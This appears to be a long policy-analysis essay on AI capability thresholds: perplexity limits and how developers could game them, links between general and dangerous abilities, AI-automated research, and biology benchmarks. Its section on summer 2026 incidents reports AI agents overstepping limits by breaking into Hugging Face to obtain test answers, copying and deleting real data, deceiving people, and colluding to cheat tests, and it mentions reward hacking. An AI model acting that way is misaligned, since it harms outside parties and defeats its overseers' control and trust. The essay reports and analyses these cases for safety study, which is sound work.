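The most damaging objection to using loss as a measure of capability is that it ignores everything after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and Faisal gives the figures.

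| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, more than a year of progress at Epoch's rate, but their losses are almost the same. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

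These examples come from a period when perplexity was an unusually poor measure of ability. OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. In the next few years, loss may track ability better than it did from 2023 to 2025. But a limit on loss would give developers a strong reason to go back to improving ability without lowering loss.

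Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the absurd example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero. Perplexity is calculated from the product of the probabilities a model gives to the words in a text, so one such word makes the product zero and the perplexity infinite.

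A subtler version would be enough, such as training a model to give one token in every 200 a thousandth of the probability it should have. Log-perplexity would rise by ln(1000) ÷ 200, or about 0.035. That is more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and users might hardly notice. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably catch blatant tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out what the developer had hidden. They are less sure that anyone could define cheating when a developer changes its training objective for other reasons.

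Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. During reinforcement learning, a model practises on thousands of artificial tasks and can learn to exploit flaws in how they are scored. Anthropic has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网.

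Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue despite a limit, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's Epoch score from its release date and the log-perplexity of the raw model underneath it, which together accounted for 90% of the variation. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models of this kind. About half of the progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better text prediction. He concludes that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown may be even smaller, since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

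A measure that lets through half of all progress could still be useful for slowing AI development. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal for that reason, although they prefer other proposals. They worry most about an "overhang", meaning improved training methods that companies discover while the limit is in force but don't use. Capability could jump if someone later steals those methods or a company abandons the agreement.

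Perplexity looks much weaker as a *milestone* after this exchange. Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among its limitations, which is presumably why he wrote "and other measurements". Kaplan would add three measurements: a score for the finished model such as the Epoch index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Two of these test for particular dangers, so his alternative is not really a single scale.

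### Do dangerous abilities follow general ability?

Even a better scale is useful only if the abilities it summarises rise together. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this by extracting a general capability score from dozens of models' results on ordinary benchmarks and checking how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. Results on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking followed it closely, so more capable models generally knew more of the dangerous material.

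That supports the premise for knowledge, but correlations of this sort make it look stronger than it is. Height predicts vocabulary very well across children aged four to fourteen, because both increase with age, but it predicts almost nothing among ten-year-olds. A sample that mixes weak old models with strong new ones has the same problem. Developers usually need to compare models from about the same period, where the relationship is likely to be weaker.

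Scores on individual tests sometimes rise with general capability and sometimes don't. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, lists reference results from several tests. On BioLP-Bench, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, GPT-4o scored 20% and the more capable o1 scored 33%, against 38.4% for the average expert. This fits a single scale of capability. But on eyeballvul, a test of finding security flaws in real software, Claude 3 Opus scored 14.1% and its generally stronger successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 13.1%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a clear advance in general ability brought no visible improvement in finding security flaws.

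Models with similar general scores can also differ a lot in specific abilities. Tested with the same template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.3% on MMLU, a broad exam, and GPT-4o scored 85.7%. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, GPT-4o scored 39.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. The small reasoning model o1-mini was very good at mathematics but scored only 7.6% on SimpleQA. A would-be weapon maker who needs an obscure fact would want a different model from one who needs help with a calculation.

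*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that, after general ability, the next strongest pattern in its data separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first group, hence the title. Agent skills matter a great deal for hacking, so a company that looked only at overall scores could underestimate how well a model in that group can hack.

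General capability is a poor guide to dangerous capability in specialised systems. A model trained on genetic sequences may help design a protein but be unable to answer a question in English, so it would score very badly on any general index. Developers can also deliberately separate the two kinds of capability. If a company removes hazardous biology from the training data, the model may be highly capable in general but weak in that area, and a tripwire based on general capability would then give a false alarm.

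The premise is therefore roughly right for ordinary chatbots over several years, but unreliable for a particular model in a particular field. A developer can use it to decide when to examine a model more closely, but not to predict the results.

### Skipping tests for weaker models

A general measure can also serve as a cheap first filter. If a new model is well behind an older one that everybody already considers safe, its developer can skip the costly tests, provided that weak general ability reliably means weak dangerous ability. The filter doesn't require strong general ability to mean danger, because strong models go on to further testing anyway.

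The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment, and recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities and still separate good models from better ones. The template from METR turns the idea into a policy. A developer skips the expensive evaluations only if its model meets three conditions:

- It scores below set levels on general benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and programming. The template suggests levels conservatively below the best models of early 2024.
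- It scores well below both leading models and human experts on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of the three conditions, the developer begins the full evaluations. It then repeats them at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times as much effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better training methods. The second and third conditions are included because the general score can miss a model with uneven abilities.

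The weaker the correlation between general ability and hacking ability, the further a new model must trail a known-safe one before a developer can skip its hacking tests. Suppose both scores follow a bell curve, the safe model is average on both, and the new model is one standard deviation behind in general ability. If the correlation is 0.9, the new model has about a 2% chance of being better at hacking than the safe one. If it is 0.7, the chance is about 16%. A developer who suspects the correlation is only 0.7 can bring the chance back to roughly 2% by skipping the tests only for models at least two standard deviations behind.

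Skipping tests requires evidence that a model can't do much. A poor pretraining loss isn't enough, even though a good one guarantees some ability. According to Kaplan's figures, o3 had the same loss as the less capable GPT-4o. Low training compute doesn't rule out ability either, as the Claude models of 2026 demonstrate. A score for the finished model, from a composite index or a set of benchmarks, is much safer to rely on, provided that the testers have brought out the model's full ability.

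The comparison also requires a safe reference model. Small developers can usually find one, but the leading companies often can't, because no existing model is more capable than their new one.

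## The case for watching the automation of AI research

One of the measurements Kaplan wanted alongside perplexity is how much AI is speeding up AI research, and many researchers would watch that one first. A model that can do their job need not be dangerous itself. The worry is that it will help its developer build stronger models sooner, and that some of those will be able to design weapons or break into well-defended networks. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers. Of these, 20 placed the automation of their own field among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and one called it "a superset worry".

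### The steps of the argument

1. AI does a growing share of the work of AI research.
2. Research as a whole then goes faster.
3. The faster research produces AI that is better at research, and the speed-up feeds itself instead of fading.
4. Dangerous abilities arrive sooner, along with all the others.
5. Safeguards, laws and defences don't speed up to match.

All five steps are empirical claims, but the strength of the evidence for them varies a lot. The first step is already happening, and companies can measure it today. The second is harder to measure, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The fourth relies on the link between general and dangerous abilities, which roughly holds for ordinary chatbots over several years. The fifth is partly a prediction about institutions, and it came up in 17 of the 25 interviews.

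Nobody has yet observed the third step, so people argue about it with models. Suppose the first doubling in the quality of AI software takes T months, and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. If k is below 1, the total time for all the doublings is

T + kT + k²T + … = T ÷ (1 − k).

With T = 12 and k = 0.7, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 40 months. That can't happen, so k must eventually rise above 1, and the dispute is over how much the software improves before then. If k is already 1.2, progress slows down even though AI helps with every doubling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the view that progress will slow in this way the "persistent bottleneck" position. Its supporters think a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything.

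### Five milestones under one name

People who disagree about whether AI is "automating AI research" often have different milestones in mind.

| Milestone | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Writing most of the code | Share of accepted code changes that AI wrote, and the share that no human steered or edited |
| Completing research tasks | Results compared with those of experts who had the same task, hardware and time |
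| Choosing experiments well | Computing power used to reach the result an expert reached |
| Speeding up research as a whole | Yearly gain in capability compared with earlier years, after allowing for extra chips and staff |
| Working without people | How long a research programme keeps producing results when no human makes a decision |

A model can reach the first of these without coming near the fourth. If coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 64% of its original time (60% + 4%), which makes it only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast, because planning, waiting for experiments and debating the results would still take the other 60%. Research may also get harder as the easy improvements run out, so a company would need more automation each year just to keep its old pace.

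AI could also reach either of the last two milestones without the other. It might make research five times as fast while people still approve every experiment, or it might run a laboratory alone but more slowly than the staff it replaced.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is easy, but their answers can be wrong. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, though that doesn't make people better at judging their own speed.

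### What researchers said would change their minds

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five came from non-profits, a start-up and a large technology firm. The most common answer was coding ability, with eight mentions, followed by "existence proofs", with five. These are single demonstrations, even unreliable ones, such as an AI system training a model of seven billion weights with very little human help. Productivity growth and a large boost to individual researchers each came up three times, and two people would watch for companies keeping their best models to themselves.

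Several of the answers are specific enough to check. One researcher at a leading company was waiting for a task horizon of 40 hours, which they estimated was about five doublings away. They assumed a doubling time of four months, which would put the milestone in spring 2027. A doctoral student wanted an AI system to propose a new method for the later stages of training and show that the method works on a model of about 30 billion weights. Another participant wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't trained on.

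The counts are small, the sample wasn't random, and one author, working alone, sorted the answers into themes. The answers also mix milestones people expected to see with evidence that would change their minds. The counts are less useful than a distinction that 15 participants, optimists and sceptics alike, drew between having good research ideas and carrying them out. Many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. If they are right, progress in coding is a poor guide to progress in the rest of AI research, and a test of research judgement would be more informative.

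### A test of choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built such a test from eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test directs the research but can't write or run experiment code. It describes an experiment, a separate coding agent (the same one in every run) runs it on a single chip and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. It has 40 hours of chip time. The 24 human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each problem set the standard.

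The main score is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed,

with both measured at the same quality of result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it matched the best human attempts with less than half the chip time. Its runs cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts'. Between 2023 and December 2025 the multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months, and since then it has doubled every 3.

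The quality of the *final* result has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration, even though recent models reach a good answer much more quickly. This is probably the paper's most important qualification for anyone worried about runaway progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined published methods, some altered a method, and none contained an invented component. None of the human submissions contained one either, so the test can't show that people are inventive in a way that models aren't. Doing well in 40 hours on one chip may simply not require inventing anything.

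The problems are also tidier than real research. When the team hid the scoring rule on four of them, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. The model also never chooses which problem to work on, a skill that is hard to score. For a benchmark of research proposals in AI safety, Anthropic collected experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals, and estimated that other researchers would agree with those preferences only 77% of the time.

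As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model. The model's estimate of the probability that better research judgement alone could sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these naive extrapolations. The exercise assumes that judgement improves as fast in research on thousands of chips as it did on one.

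### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remain involved even as AI takes over some components. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

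On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the phrase covered AI systems that help researchers design, tune and debug the next models, though it often suggests a machine redesigning itself. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

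Under that definition, both statements can be true. AI could be a major factor in Google's gains even if the pace of those gains stays the same, because the pace might have slowed without AI.

Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with the faster release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, which sounds like acceleration, but the models differ in how they trade speed against depth, and a company can release variants faster without improving its best model faster. Three of the four came out after Argon, so he had newer experience to draw on. Five weeks is a short time for research to speed up, though a modest speed-up might have gone unnoticed in October. The Epoch index rises by 16.6 points a year, so 20% faster research would add less than one extra point in three months.

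Both statements come from a company with something to gain. It has reason to understate the speed-up in a safety report, since admitting a large one invites demands for stronger safeguards, while a chief speaking to the *Financial Times* has reason to sound ahead of his rivals. The October finding is better evidence about the speed of research because it concerns a quantity that could have turned out differently.

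The TasteVal results don't contradict it. A model's good judgement speeds up a company's research only where the company lets the model choose the experiments, and in October people at Google were still steering most of the work.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which a small METR team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. The two companies may differ, or they may have measured different things. I wouldn't treat the doubling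 as settled, but some acceleration at Anthropic looks more likely than none.

### Two proposed thresholds

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds after a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries.

A company crosses the first milestone when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether losing the agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Workshop participants wanted developers to understand, by that point, the safety-critical details of how their models are trained and tested, and to be able to detect agents misusing computing power, for example by starting an unapproved training run.

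The second threshold is about speed. AI agents cross it if they can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities under these conditions:

- They do it quickly, for example within a year.
- They use less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.
- They need no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

"Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before this point, developers should be telling their governments promptly about new dangers and protecting their software even against very well-funded thieves. Theft matters because a stolen model that can improve itself may become dangerous months later. But 100 times the frontier's training compute is a generous reading of "little compute", and few thieves could obtain that much.

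The first threshold is a good definition because it measures what AI contributes instead of counting lines of code, but it's hard to apply. We can try it on Anthropic using METR's central estimate, with the pace of improvement as a rough stand-in for productivity. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, the pace without it would be 1.2 times the old one instead of 2, a loss of 40%. If output is proportional to staff, laying off half would reduce it by 50%, so Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold. If output grows only with the square root of staff, because everybody is waiting for the same chips, laying off half would reduce it by 29%, and Anthropic has crossed it. A company could get firmer numbers by taking AI away from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks, though its managers would strongly object.

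Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as communication tools rather than triggers. One of Field's interviewees explained why a trigger is difficult here, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it.

### If chips are the limit

Computing power came up as a possible constraint in 11 of the interviews. A large training experiment can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a million automated researchers can't make it finish sooner. They would produce more ideas than anybody could test. On this view, even if AI did 95% of the work at a company, the supply of chips would still limit progress.

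Better judgement can partly make up for limited hardware, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments can get twice as much done on the same chips. TasteVal is meant to measure this judgement, though only for experiments that run one after another on a single chip. METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

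So the objection is very strong against inferring a speed-up from the share of automated work, but much weaker against measuring the speed directly, since the measurement would reflect any slowdown caused by a shortage of chips.

### Who can see it, and how soon

The companies hold the data for that measurement, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes. Much of what outsiders know comes from employees with a reason to emphasise AI's contribution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that yearly assessments would be too slow if progress speeds up, and that no company wants to be the first to share figures that might help rivals or attract regulators. It recommends common formats for this data and suggests sharing it through a trusted consortium. It also proposes, as one possible trigger, that planners stop assuming slow progress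 once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Even outside evaluators with unusually good access may be unable to publish much of the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers largely have to trust that the evidence supports those conclusions.

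The warning may also come too late to be useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is possibly less than a year away. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If both are right, a government that starts preparing when it sees research accelerate will be at least a year late. Governments therefore have reason to start before the milestone, and to doubt that it would work as a tripwire.

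Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed creating some lead time by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Ninety days is far shorter than two years of preparation, and it is about as long as the TasteVal multiplier now takes to double. The wait would at least give testers a chance to examine each model before it helps build its successor. Enforcing it wouldn't require measuring the pace of research, but somebody would have to decide which models count as "much stronger".

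## The case for watching real-world effects instead of tests

Most of the milestones so far describe what a model can do, but some researchers would rather watch what happens once people use it. One of their claims is that no level of capability marks the arrival of danger, because AI's effects depend on who adopts it, what they let it do and how well everyone else is defended. A second, stronger claim is that governments should change policy only in response to incidents and measured harm. The best-known defenders of the first claim more or less reject the second.

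### Why general AI might not be a milestone

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of tasks. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have nothing to act on. They say the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its use had immediate effects. They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor sudden. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while other people saw a marginal improvement.

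Their economic argument is that inventions take time to affect the economy. After a laboratory invents a method, companies have to build products from it, staff have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Electricity and computing took decades to go through these stages. In a podcast episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor gives the lasting demand for radiologists as an example of AI's slow adoption.

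In discussing catastrophic risk, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. That power depends on the access people give it. Writing a complicated program takes capability, but ordering materials or directing experiments also takes permission. They argue that as long as people control the permissions, no test score marks the point where humanity loses control.

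The argument from slow adoption is much stronger for the economy than for deliberate harm. Suppose 1% of firms adopt a new model in its first year and it raises their output by 20%. If all firms are of similar size, total output rises by only 0.2%. But if 1% of a thousand criminal groups adopt it, ten groups have it, and one may be enough to cause serious harm. Criminals also face delays, such as finding someone to launder the money, but they don't have to wait for a regulator's approval.

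Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend using effects as an early warning. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world as much as the system, and nobody could confirm that a system met it until AI had spread almost everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI that improves itself, which they accept might have sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan keeps that exception but maintains that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call for evidence on self-improvement and on how fast AI spreads. They also want resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central.

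### Levels defined by effects on society

An older proposal keeps the idea of thresholds but defines them by social change. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) objected that terms such as "human-level AI" direct attention to machines that resemble people, when a system could transform society without doing so. They proposed three levels, all based on "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo.

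| Level | Change the AI could cause | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change in one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | Change extreme enough to radically alter measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

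They thought that existing AI might already reach the lowest level if governments used it widely for surveillance. An imitation test would never flag a surveillance system, which doesn't need to hold a conversation.

The levels are useful for specifying which changes matter, but not for warning of them in time. A government that waits to confirm that a change is irreversible will be too late to reverse it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone avoid this by classifying AI according to its *potential* for such change, but that requires predicting effects from what the system can do, and capability tests already have that problem. They also concede that radical change might come without smaller changes first to warn of it.

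### Should governments wait for harm?

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, comes close to the second claim. Its author, who is writing a history of hacking, thinks we learn very little from speculating about what AI agents might do and a great deal from accidents. In 1988, a graduate student's experiment, the Morris worm, got out of control and infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Five weeks later, a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University was announced. The lesson came with little harm because the worm was an accident and investigators could work out what had happened. The author warns that banning whole categories of experiments could hold back progress without making anybody safer.

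Supporters of this view can also point to precautions that look unnecessary in hindsight. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model about nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller versions.

Precautions can even hurt defenders. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach to AI after Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. According to the newsletter Platformer, the administration made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Because of these limits, Hugging Face couldn't use the best American models to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into it in July 2026, so it turned to Chinese ones.

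False alarms are hard to count, though, because when a safeguard prevents harm, the result looks the same from outside as if the danger had never existed.

The main objection to waiting is that the first serious event might be the catastrophe. Defenders reply that small incidents usually come first. Suppose that small incidents and catastrophes happen independently, at steady rates of s and c per year. The chance that the first event is a catastrophe is then

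c ÷ (s + c).

If there are 19 small incidents for every catastrophe, that chance is 5%. But s should include only incidents that somebody notices. A failed break-in often leaves records on the target's computers, while a failed attempt to make a biological weapon may leave nothing that anyone else sees.

Institutions also need time to act on a warning. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay describes how the network of response teams that followed the Morris worm took more than fifteen years to build. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, the chance of one during a fifteen-year response is 26%, compared with 4% during a two-year response. The essay accepts that the world doesn't have two decades this time.

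### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents had acted outside their remit during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which had disclosed the break-in five days earlier. Anthropic (2026) described three incidents on 30 July and later added a fourth, from January. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, followed in August. In all three organisations' tests, the testers had switched off safeguards that normally limit hacking.

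| Models tested by | What the agents did | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test | Restricted, but the models got around the restriction |
| Anthropic | Gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents | Left open by mistake |
| AISI | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some aimed at deceiving real people | Allowed on purpose |

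AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model copied a real company's user data and deleted records.

There is a reasonable case that the tests were flawed. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, attributes the breakouts to flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. AISI had not told the agents to avoid acting against outsiders, and mistakes in some of its instructions led agents to treat the task as having no permitted solution. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt.

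The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sees the same events as a warning. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) counts them as documented cases of worrying behaviour, as opposed to behaviour that researchers have only described in theory, and puts them at level 2 on a scale of lost control from 0 to 5. AISI urges caution but calls its own case a "direction of travel that warrants immediate attention". The AI sceptic Gary Marcus accepts in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that there is some nuance, but he also thinks people are right to be concerned.

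In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in that record. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

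Flaws in the tests explain how some of the agents got internet access, but not everything the agents did with it. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went outside the exercise even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. This is good evidence of a problem with the models, though it is little help in judging whether they could cause a catastrophe.

The incidents also complicate the distinction between capability and power. It fits AISI's case well, because people had given the agents internet access, but not OpenAI's, where the models used their capability to obtain access that nobody had given them.

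The evidence doesn't clearly favor either tests or real-world effects. Tests had already shown that models could carry out long hacking operations, and Hugging Face wrote that the break-in matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting (Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*). But Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning that its models would behave this badly. Watching only for harm in ordinary use would have given no warning either, since AISI knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The warning came from incidents that happened only because somebody was running tests.

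The responses came within about three weeks, which supports the view that small incidents can prompt institutions to act. Anthropic paused its hacking evaluations on 23 July, according to Forkast. OpenAI accepted slower research in return for stricter controls and brought in outside reviewers, and AISI began adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. According to IST, a congressional subcommittee requested a briefing and state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records. On 6 August, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act said that AISI's findings made passing the bill more urgent.

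Changing the models has been harder. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%. On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Anthropic and AISI had each turned a real incident into a new test, which is probably the best use of a small incident.

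### Counting incidents

The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard people look. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, because its first search missed the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of its models was colluding to cheat on tests, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

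Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Much of the increase since July probably comes from searching more widely and counting milder events, because models can't have become thousands of times more dangerous in that time.

Rates are more informative than totals. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Even these rates are unreliable, because the runs weren't independent. Some later agents found and used what earlier ones had left online. Public totals can also mix tests with ordinary use. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists the AISI case as *Incident 1633*.

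### Observations that would favour watching effects

Models that anyone can download offer the clearest comparison, because users can remove their safeguards. Suppose such a model passes a limit evaluation for some kind of attack, then circulates for two years while losses from that kind of attack stay flat. The developer's safeguards couldn't explain why losses didn't rise. Either the evaluation was wrong or society's defences were good enough, and in both cases figures on harm would have been a better guide to the danger than the evaluation. For hacking, one such figure is the share of known software flaws that attackers exploit. Measurable outcomes also make disputes easier to settle, which helps explain why superforecasters tend to prefer questions about concrete harm.

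The case for watching effects would also be stronger if small incidents regularly came before large ones, early enough for institutions to respond. After each serious event, investigators could look for earlier, milder events of the same kind and record whether anybody had noticed them at the time. If nobody had noticed any before a disaster, that would count heavily against waiting for incidents.

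Defences matter to the comparison too. If weak and strong models did similar damage to poorly protected hospitals, and neither did much to well-protected banks, a survey of defences would predict harm better than any test of the models.

Researchers could make these observations fairly quickly for fraud and hacking, where small events are common and victims often notice them. They would learn far less from the absence of an engineered pandemic. If the chance of one were 2% a year, a decade would still pass without one 82% of the time. If the chance were 0.1% a year, that figure would be 99%. Ten years without one would therefore barely help researchers tell a serious danger from one twenty times smaller.

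## Whether biology tests predict help with weapons

Because the absence of an attack is such weak evidence, whether AI helps people make biological weapons has to be judged mostly by tests. Testers have tried roughly five kinds. Multiple-choice exams are the furthest from dangerous work. The others are tests of research skills, questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, trials in which people write plans, and trials in which beginners work in a real laboratory. Models now beat experts on some tests of the first three kinds. People disagree about whether those scores are evidence of what a beginner could do with a model's help.

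### Exams and troubleshooting questions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. Specialists wrote the questions from threat models and removed the sensitive ones, so the test covers knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing would earn 25%. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology part in March 2024.

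Li and colleagues warned that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. It may also have memorised the answers, since many of the biology questions came from papers that anyone can read online.

LAB-Bench, from 2024, tests everyday research skills such as reading figures, finding facts in papers and spotting errors in laboratory instructions. Models did badly on many of its tasks at first, but they have since come close to the maximum or overtaken people on several parts. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a successor with more than 1,900 tasks that cover similar skills in a more realistic form. Models have to write an answer instead of picking one, and often have to find the right document first. They scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original. A large part of their apparent skill therefore depended on the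 format of the questions, and neither test involves work in a laboratory.

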